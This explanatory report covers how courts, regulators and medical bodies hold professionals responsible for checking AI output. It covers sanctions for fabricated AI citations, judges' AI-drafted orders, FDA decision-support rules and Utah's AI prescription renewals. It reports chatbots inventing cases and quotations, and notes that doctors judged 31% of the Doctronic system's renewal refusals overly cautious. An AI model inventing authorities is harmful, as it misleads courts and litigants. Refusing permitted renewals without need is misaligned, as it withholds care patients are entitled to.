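Several lawyers often sign the same brief. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in February 2026 that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities had violated Rule 11, although it released one of them from further sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Receiving a brief late may be a reason for a lighter penalty, but it is also a reason not to sign. The judge in *Withers*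 was less lenient with the local lawyers.

### What the check has to cover

In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, a lawyer representing herself cited seven non-existent cases in her appeal. She had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument she had written, and it returned one that did not exist. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit ordered her to pay Frontier $1,000 and sent its order to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland, where she is licensed. The judges said a lawyer's basic duty is to confirm that every cited case exists and supports the proposition it is cited for, and that the quotations are accurate (Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026)).

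In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, the defendants pointed out in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. The brief still cited one case for a principle about fiduciaries having a financial stake in the companies they serve, although the case concerned someone's use of company money for personal benefit.

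Rollo insisted that the authorities were real and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Vice Chancellor Lori Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate when a lawyer had submitted false citations. If the cases were real, a search for their names would have found nothing wrong with the corrected brief, and someone had to read them to find the errors.

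Rollo was better prepared than most lawyers to avoid this. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing an AI search tool for it. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November 2026 the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. She did not hold the firm responsible, because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and it had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. These safeguards were "exceptional circumstances" under Delaware's Rule 11. The Butler Snow and *Withers* decisions had left open whether a policy could protect a firm.

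The newer rules are less clear than *Amarsingh* about false descriptions of real cases. Florida's "accurately cited" might mean that the description of a case must be right, or only that its name and page number must be. New York's "other material" could include an invented holding, but a lawyer facing sanctions would surely argue that it doesn't. Rule 11 covers both invented cases and false descriptions of real ones, since a case that doesn't support an argument doesn't supply existing law for it.

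None of these signatures certifies that a brief is complete. The conduct rules require lawyers to tell the judge about controlling authority that directly contradicts their position, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. But this duty covers only authority the lawyer knows about, and she may not know about a case that her AI tool failed to find.

### Litigants without a lawyer

Rule 11 also binds self-represented litigants, as do the Florida, New York and Tenth Circuit rules. Until December 2025, the AI rule of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas required only self-represented litigants to verify AI-generated content. The court then extended it to everyone. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) explains that the court was seeing more filings with unchecked AI-generated content.

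These litigants have fewer means of complying. They usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases, according to *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). They can look up many opinions for free on CourtListener, a non-profit archive, but judging whether an opinion supports an argument takes training. Many use AI because they have no other help. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

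Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", so judges can expect less from a layperson, and some do. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a Delaware magistrate declined to sanction a self-represented plaintiff in November 2025 but ordered him to certify any future AI use. Months earlier, in *An v. Archblock*, Delaware's Court of Chancery had denied a litigant's motion because of false citations and then issued an *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*.

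The Tenth Circuit was harsher in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), where a self-represented woman appealed the dismissal of her employment discrimination claims with a brief that cited 11 non-existent cases. The judges upheld the dismissal because she had filed her original complaint too late, and held in the alternative that they would dismiss the appeal as a sanction. She must also state under penalty of perjury whether she used AI in any future filing with the court, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. Two months later, the same court declined to dismiss the appeal of Amarsingh, a lawyer. Amarsingh had cited only seven fake cases and had expressed remorse, and both women would have lost anyway. Even so, the layperson received the penalty that could have ended her case.

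The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (2025), a group of bankruptcy judges who hear appeals, already has a gentler procedure. It holds parties "singularly responsible" for verifying what they file. If a pleading turns out to be false because of apparent AI use, the panel strikes it and allows 14 days to file a corrected one, though it can still impose sanctions. This seems better suited to people who didn't know that chatbots invent cases, but the opponent has to deal with the same pleading twice.

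### Whether fabricated citations are becoming rarer

The most widely used count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French researcher whose database tracks legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented content (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Williams put the count at more than 2,293 incidents in 2026. Henderson reports that in November of that year, Charlotin said the number of cases worldwide had fallen during the year, and credited greater awareness and better AI models.

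Liu and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year.

The two findings are probably compatible. The newest AI model in the Princeton study dates from late 2025, and the study's count of filings seems to stop early in 2026, so it would miss most of the year in which Charlotin saw a fall. The study also plots a running total, which can level off but never fall. The two sources are not independent, because the Princeton researchers merged Charlotin's data with their own. They count filings, whereas Charlotin counts decisions, which come later. Rollo, for example, filed his brief in January 2026, and the judge sanctioned him in November. Some of the fall in 2026 could therefore reflect better filings in 2025, or judges who no longer write about every fake case.

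If the fall is real, it happened while more people were using AI. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which software flagged about 1% as containing AI-written text in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such detectors are unreliable. Brinsa describes a Stanford study in which changing one setting raised the flagged share of the same complaints from about 10% to about 98%. But if the increase is roughly right, the risk that an AI-assisted filing leads to one of these decisions has fallen faster than the number of decisions.

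The evidence is mixed on whether better models explain the fall. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They used the default free models, which was sensible because the people who file fabricated material have mostly used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). About 25% of citations were fake in the earliest models and 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake with that version of GPT-4o and about a 74% chance with GPT-5.1. The study did not test models released in 2026, which may well do better.

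Counts of affected cases in Britain vary with what people include. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, but some are only suspected (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau's count includes other problems with AI as well as fake citations. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

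Even a single case can be hard to classify. A commercial tracker listed *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska appeal, as an AI incident, although the lawyer denied using AI and the court never established where the fictitious cases she cited came from.

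## Judges: a decision that may not be delegated

Judges have long signed text that other people wrote. In the United States, law clerks (junior lawyers who work in a judge's chambers) draft many opinions, and some judges sign orders that the winning side's lawyer prepared. Most guidance on AI allows software to help in similar ways, as long as the judge decides the case personally. When judges sign a ruling, they don't certify how they checked it, so the parties usually can't tell whether a judge has followed the guidance.

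### What it means to decide personally

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered this question in 2024. A judge in Cartagena had ruled that a health insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment without charging the family, and had included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court held that the judge had not violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

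The order matters because a judge who starts from a persuasive draft may just look for reasons to agree with it. But deciding first is not a complete safeguard if AI then writes the reasons. Judges sometimes find, while writing the reasons for a decision, that the argument doesn't work, and they change their minds. A chatbot can write plausible reasons for either side, so a judge who leaves the reasons to it loses this test. A judge who relies on a law clerk's draft has a similar problem, but a good clerk who couldn't make the argument work would tell the judge.

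### England and Wales

The main text for judges in England and Wales is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). It is advisory and also applies to clerks and other support staff. The latest version, reprinted in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, is dated October 31, 2025. An official copy dated October 8 has the same wording on judges' duties.

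Under this guidance, judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". They must check any information from an AI tool before relying on it and always read the underlying documents. This is stricter than the American Bar Association's contract example, in which a lawyer reads only a sample. A judge may ask AI to summarise a long witness statement but still has to read the statement, so she will notice if the summary leaves out an alibi. Having to read the statement means the summary saves her much less time, though it may help her find a passage again weeks later.

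The guidance lists summaries, presentations and administrative work, such as composing emails, as tasks where AI could be useful. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently. It also advises against using it for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason may not last, since models have improved considerably since October 2025. Judges would still have to decide personally, because that duty doesn't depend on how well the software reasons.

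In October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) to its existing guidance, which remains in force. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom and have web access disabled. The older guidance still explains how to turn off the chat history in public chatbots, so the two texts are not fully consistent.

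The judiciary also ran pilots that tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Detailed results would be more useful to judges than a general instruction to verify everything.

### Guidance for American judges

A task force of federal judges and court staff sent interim guidance to all US federal courts on July 31, 2025. The courts did not publish it, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that users exercise extreme caution with novel legal questions and independently verify all AI output. Judges and staff are accountable for work they do with AI, and so are those who approve its use. These are recommendations, so a judge who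 ignores them has not necessarily broken any rule.

Nothing seems to have replaced the interim guidance. According to InternetUA, Judge Sidney Thomas, the head of the task force, said in September 2026 that it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and that more work could follow within a year. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Judge Xavier Rodriguez explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

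Rodriguez also helped write guidelines for judges that the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published in 2025. These are advisory too, and they reserve judicial authority for the judge. They are more open than the English guidance to using AI for legal research. They suggest, for example, using it to check whether the parties' filings have misstated the law or left out relevant authority. This seems a good use of an unreliable tool. If the AI suggests a case that neither side cited, the judge can look it up, and ruling out a false suggestion takes only a few minutes. But if it suggests nothing, the judge shouldn't conclude that the briefs are complete.

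New York's state courts have a firmer policy. Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct* describes an interim policy from October 2025 that covers judges and other court staff and sets out appropriate and prohibited uses. The policy limits judges and staff to approved products and requires AI training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). Yet in June 2026 a consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that the center knew of no state court system that had specifically mandated AI training for judicial officers. Either the center had missed New York's policy or the consultant meant something narrower.

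The National Center for State Courts sorts judicial uses of AI by risk. Drafting opinions is a moderate risk and requires verification by a person. Outputs that affect legal rights, such as predictions of a defendant's risk, are high risk and require significant review. The Center says AI should never automate decisions about life, imprisonment, family or housing. The distinction between moderate and high risk is hard to apply, because an opinion usually affects somebody's legal rights. A judge who treats an AI-drafted opinion as moderate risk might check its citations but give too little thought to whether its reasoning is her own.

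It is also uncertain how many judges need such guidance. Jaitley and colleagues found that more than 60% of responding federal judges had used AI, but only 22.3% of those surveyed responded. The share for the whole sample could range from about 14%, if none of the other judges used AI, to about 91%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible. Judges who are interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, which would make 60% too high. But the survey went out two months after two federal judges had publicly admitted to AI errors, which may have made some judges who use AI reluctant to reply.

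### International guidelines and the EU AI Act

Satterthwaite's 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, noted that individual judges around the world often use AI on an ad hoc basis. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has since issued advisory guidelines for courts. They emphasise human oversight and auditability, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. A summary on the blog Practice Source raises the concern that software that proposes a sentence or applies the law to the facts may steer the reasoning before a human signs the judgment. If so, the signature alone doesn't establish that the judge made the decision.

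Guidance differs on whether judges should tell the parties that they used AI. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, require transparency when judges use generative AI to draft decisions. The English guidance does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, and the American interim guidance asks them to consider disclosure. Disclosure would help a losing party decide what to check, but it could also lead to appeals about the software rather than the ruling. Another objection is that judges don't normally disclose which clerk wrote a draft. The case for disclosure is stronger when AI has helped with the reasoning than when it has only corrected the grammar.

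The EU AI Act, unlike these guidelines, is binding law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. This category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, and some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Article 26 requires the court or other organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary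 competence, training and authority.

A judge could have all these abilities and still approve a draft without checking it, because Article 14 doesn't specify how closely she must examine each output. But Article 13 of the Act requires makers to tell users how accurate a high-risk system is, which would partly address Williams's objection that the person responsible for checking lacks the information to do it. It is less clear how these rules apply when a clerk uses a general-purpose chatbot, since whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what its maker intended it for.

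The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems such as judicial tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. European judges therefore cannot yet rely on Article 14 when they choose a tool.

### Two American orders and an Argentine conviction

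In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer pointed out in a letter the next month that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them. Neals withdrew the opinion. In a letter that the Administrative Office passed to Grassley in October, he explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. The draft had not gone through his chambers' usual review, as Murph (2026) recounts in *Guardrails First*.

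Neals had already banned his staff from using generative AI for research and drafting, but only orally. He has since put the ban in writing. A written policy is harder for an intern to misunderstand, but it still relies on interns to obey it. A careful review before the opinion was issued could have caught the errors whether or not the intern obeyed.

Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court in southern Mississippi made more serious errors. On July 20, 2025, he temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on an early draft. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in the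 roles it listed. It also attributed to the law four phrases that were not in it, and relied on declarations from four people who may not exist.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date. When the state asked him to restore the first version, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected order still cited a non-existent appeal case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

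Wingate, also in a letter for Grassley, explained that the clerk had used Perplexity only as a "foundational drafting assistant" and that the court had docketed the draft before his chambers' standard review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final version. The printouts should expose an invented case, because nobody can print it from a legal database. They won't expose an invented plaintiff, which the second clerk would catch only by comparing the draft with the case file. The skipped review explains only the errors in the first order. Somebody in chambers corrected that order after the state complained, and the corrected version still contained the fake case.

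The task force sent out the interim federal guidance 11 days after Wingate's first order, too late to prevent either error. The guidance might not have helped anyway, because both judges had a review process and the drafts left chambers without going through it.

In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in southern Argentina, annulled a man's robbery conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge. The first judge's ruling still contained a chatbot's remark that a revised section was ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and that was enough to annul the conviction without finding an invented case or a false fact.

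### What can happen to a judge who does not check

A judge who learns of an error can withdraw or correct the ruling, as Neals and Wingate both did. This is quick, but it leaves the judge in charge of correcting their own mistake. Wingate's correction was incomplete, and it removed the evidence from public view. The appeal judges later called themselves "lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original order.

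An appeal is more independent. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit overturned the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate issued against the law after his first order, and gave the case to another judge. The court called the earlier proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which overturned the injunction and reassigned the case. The court did not sanction Wingate.

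The immediate harm fell on the people who had sued to stop the law. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and the plaintiffs must argue before a new judge more than a year after first winning. They might have lost the injunction anyway, since the majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents.

American appeal courts often uphold a ruling despite errors if those errors made no difference to the result. At the hearing, one Fifth Circuit judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard to establish when nobody outside chambers knows how the judge used the draft. The Argentine court avoided this problem by treating doubt about who had done the reasoning as reason enough to annul the ruling.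 That approach better protects the duty to decide personally, but it could require a new trial even where the result was plainly right.

Even when a judge and a lawyer share the fault, only the lawyer may be penalised. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that a lawyer had prepared and that relied on two fictitious cases. The state's Court of Appeals overturned the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise the judge.

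Disciplinary bodies have to avoid punishing judges for their legal conclusions. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a US federal judge, but the chief judge of the circuit can dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A complaint that a judge misread a case would probably fail on this ground, but one that the judge issued an order without anyone checking it seems different, since it concerns how the judge did the work. Penalties include a public reprimand and a temporary stop on new cases, but only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment. No disciplinary body seems to have publicly sanctioned Neals or Wingate.

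In November 2023, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's judges, opened an inquiry that could lead to discipline for a federal judge who had signed a ruling citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed an overworked member of his staff.

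## Doctors: independent clinical judgment

A doctor who acts on an AI recommendation is supposed to be able to justify the treatment without citing the AI. Licensing bodies can discipline doctors who can't, and they judge the doctor's decision against the standard of care. Device regulators evaluate the software. In the United States, whether a product counts as a device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations.

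### Following or rejecting a recommendation

State medical boards license American doctors and can discipline them, but have no power over AI software. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a statement by the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), sets out what the FSMB thinks boards should expect of doctors who use AI. The statement is advisory, but an article on JD Supra advises doctors to take note of it because the FSMB represents 71 boards that do have power over them.

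A doctor who follows an AI tool's recommendation should be prepared to explain why. Following it without a reason of her own "may not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well. The lawyer who signed a brief without reading it would fail the same test, even though the brief turned out to be correct.

A doctor who consults the tool must record that she did and how she used the result. When she rejects its advice, she should also document her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly.

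These duties make agreeing with the software slightly easier than disagreeing. Suppose a tool recommends a higher dose of a blood pressure drug, but the doctor suspects that the patient's reading was high because he had run from the car park. She has to write down why if she leaves the dose alone, but if she raises it, she needs to give a reason only when somebody asks. When she agrees, her record may look the same whether or not she thought about the advice. The FSMB could ask for a sentence of reasons in both cases, although busy doctors might just paste in the software's explanation.

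The FSMB also expects that a doctor who disagrees with the software's advice will generally do so because following it would fall below the standard of care. That seems too narrow, because two treatments can both be acceptable and the patient may prefer the one the software ranked second.

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to have its leaders lobby for laws under which AI tools would "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The resolution imposes no duty on doctors. The AMA's earlier principles on AI recommend that doctors apply their own judgment sooner in a patient's care when an AI error could do more harm, but they don't prescribe what doctors should record.

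In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors and applies its general standards, *Good medical practice*, to work done with AI. A doctor who seriously departs from these standards can lose her registration. She remains responsible for decisions she makes with software's help, and her notes should normally record the clinical findings, the treatment and the decisions. The 2024 edition has no special rule for disagreeing with software, so a British doctor records much the same things whether she accepts or rejects its advice. This avoids the imbalance in the FSMB's guidance, but it means the notes may not mention the AI.

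### The American test for software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include a lot of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians patient-specific recommendations. The exemption is binding law, under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and a product must meet all four of its criteria to qualify.

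*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an advisory document, explains how the FDA interprets the criteria. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to the one issued on January 6.

The first criterion excludes software that analyses a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a monitoring system. Software that analyses an X-ray is therefore a device, however well its output is explained, while software that works from the radiologist's written report may not be. The software can use a single blood glucose result, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern.

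Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information. This can be information about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or general material such as clinical guidelines and published studies.

The third criterion requires the software to support or give recommendations to a health professional, so software that advises patients directly is a device. The FDA takes this to mean that the software should offer options and leave the decision to the professional. If only one option is clinically appropriate, such as a particular antibiotic, software that recommends only that option is technically a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the product meets the other criteria.

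The fourth criterion most resembles the professions' own rules. The maker must intend the clinician to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. The FDA suggests that makers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and flag any missing or unexpected patient data.

Two of the FDA's examples differ almost only on this last point. One product ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, both show the doctor what they took from the medical record, and neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer product, which is not a device, also supplies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and lists the drugs' warnings.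 The depression product is a device because it does not supply the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or list the warnings.

An oncologist using the cancer product could open the best-matching study and find that it enrolled nobody over 70, although her patient is 82. A psychiatrist using the depression product would see a ranking but could not trace it to particular studies. She could still compare the ranking with what she knows about the treatments, but without help from the software.

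The test is whether the maker has made it possible for doctors to review the product's recommendations for themselves, so the cancer product would remain exempt even if no oncologist ever opened a study. A product that fails the test comes under the device rules rather than being banned, and those rules can require the maker to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. This is sensible, since a regulator's review matters more when doctors can't review the recommendations themselves.

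### When the model cannot show its reasons or time is short

Many AI models reach their results through calculations that even specialists can't interpret, so people often call them black boxes. The FDA's fourth criterion does not exclude them outright, because a maker can describe the general method, the data and the validation results without explaining every calculation.

But a general description is not enough. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram report. It does not meet the requirement because doctors can't tell which information it considers or which variables most influenced a recommendation. They also have too little detail about the data to judge whether the software's results apply to their own patients.

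Even with all this, a doctor might be unable to tell whether the recommendation was right for her patient. If validation showed that the software was right for 95% of similar women, she would have good reason to take the recommendation seriously, but she would not know whether this patient was among the other 5%.

Some makers add a second program that explains the model's output. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto point out in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (2025) that such explanations only approximate what the model did and can mislead, and that doctors can't always use them effectively.

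The FSMB would allow black-box tools, but it expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the tool arrived at its output. She must also explain why following or ignoring the output meets the standard of care. The first requirement seems to invite guesswork, because a doctor can usually think of a plausible explanation for a model's output. The second is more useful because she can meet it using the examination, the patient's history and the clinical guidelines, without knowing how the model works.

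This has a drawback, however. A model may be most valuable when it detects something that doctors can't, but then the doctor has no independent grounds for agreeing with it. Trials of the model would have to justify using it in such cases, and the doctor's review would add little.

The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid the device rules, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the previous guidance dealt with time pressure under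 the third criterion, and the FDA still hasn't clarified which decisions are time-critical.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it expects to be worse when a decision is urgent. But a hospital can also put doctors under time pressure in routine work. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that introduces accurate software, asks its doctors only to confirm or flag the suggestions, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The doctors soon accept nearly every suggestion, and they take the blame when one is wrong. The FDA's test would not prevent this, since the maker may have designed the software in good faith for a doctor with time to think.

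### Hospitals and AI-written notes

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use. The guidance recommends that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, assess tools before using them, monitor their performance and train staff. It also encourages confidential reporting of safety incidents.

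Monitoring matters because an individual doctor sees too few cases to learn how often a tool fails. If a sepsis alarm misses one case in ten, a doctor who treats five sepsis patients a year could easily go that long without seeing a miss. The hospital could find the pattern across all its wards. The FSMB also recommends that hospitals give doctors reports on how each tool performs.

In April 2025, NHS England issued guidance on ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England expects clinicians to review and correct the draft before anyone acts on it. Organisations that adopt a scribe must also assess its clinical safety. The FSMB likewise holds that doctors keep their duty to review records made with AI, and it warns that inadequate records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

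Reviewing a note straight after the visit is a fairly good check, because the doctor can compare it with what she remembers. If the scribe left out an allergy, she may well notice then, but she is much less likely to notice at seven in the evening with 20 notes to approve. Listening to the recording would be more reliable, but it would take as long as the consultation and cancel the time the scribe saved. The FSMB does not set a deadline for the review.

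### State laws that require a human reviewer

A Texas statute, Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record if they review all records created with AI. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and practitioners must tell patients that they use the technology. Violations can bring civil penalties as well as discipline. The word "all" seems to rule out checking only a sample, and California's proposed comment for lawyers might also rule it out.

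California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities and practices to add a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. They don't need the disclaimer if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives practices an incentive to review messages but also to approve them quickly, and patients who get no disclaimer can't tell how carefully the message was reviewed.

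Insurers also use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay for it. In California, Senate Bill 1120 bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

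This describes verification better than the Texas law on records does, because it names things to look at besides the AI's output. It doesn't say how long the reviewer must spend on them. Texas went further on insurance in Senate Bill 815, which bars the firms and staff who review claims from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". They may still use one for administrative support and fraud detection. An insurer could argue that software that only sorts files for a human reviewer is administrative support, even if the sorting influences which claims the reviewer denies.

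Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that a policy from the AMA's June 2026 meeting opposes using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physicians.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions without a doctor making the decision. The programme launched in January 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The company Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and covers about 190 drugs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Its system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

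The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares this with a national prescription database, then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and laboratory tests. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

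The agreement phases out most human review. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they still check every renewal, but afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% each month. Later accounts differ. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests for each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, when the signed agreement has them check all of them.

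The doctor named on each prescription renewal may not have to answer for it to the licensing authority. Utah agreed not to take licensing action against a Doctronic clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. Read literally, the agreement does not protect a doctor who reviews a request, so a doctor could face more professional risk for checking the AI's work than for serving only as the named prescriber.

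Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Patients keep any legal remedy they have against the company, and Utah can end the agreement at any time. The company therefore takes on most of the responsibility a doctor would normally have.

The results of the first five months look fairly good, but they have important limits. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although Utah has started an independent review.

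The doctors also based their judgments on information that the AI had gathered, which makes this a weak check. The list of drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose dose can depend on age, weight and kidney function. If a patient didn't know that her kidneys had worsened and the AI didn't obtain the test result, a doctor reading the same answers could approve the same wrong dose. The 97% figure would then include this error as a success.

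In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because otherwise people can stay on outdated treatment for years. But according to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI may ask some patients more questions than they are asked now.

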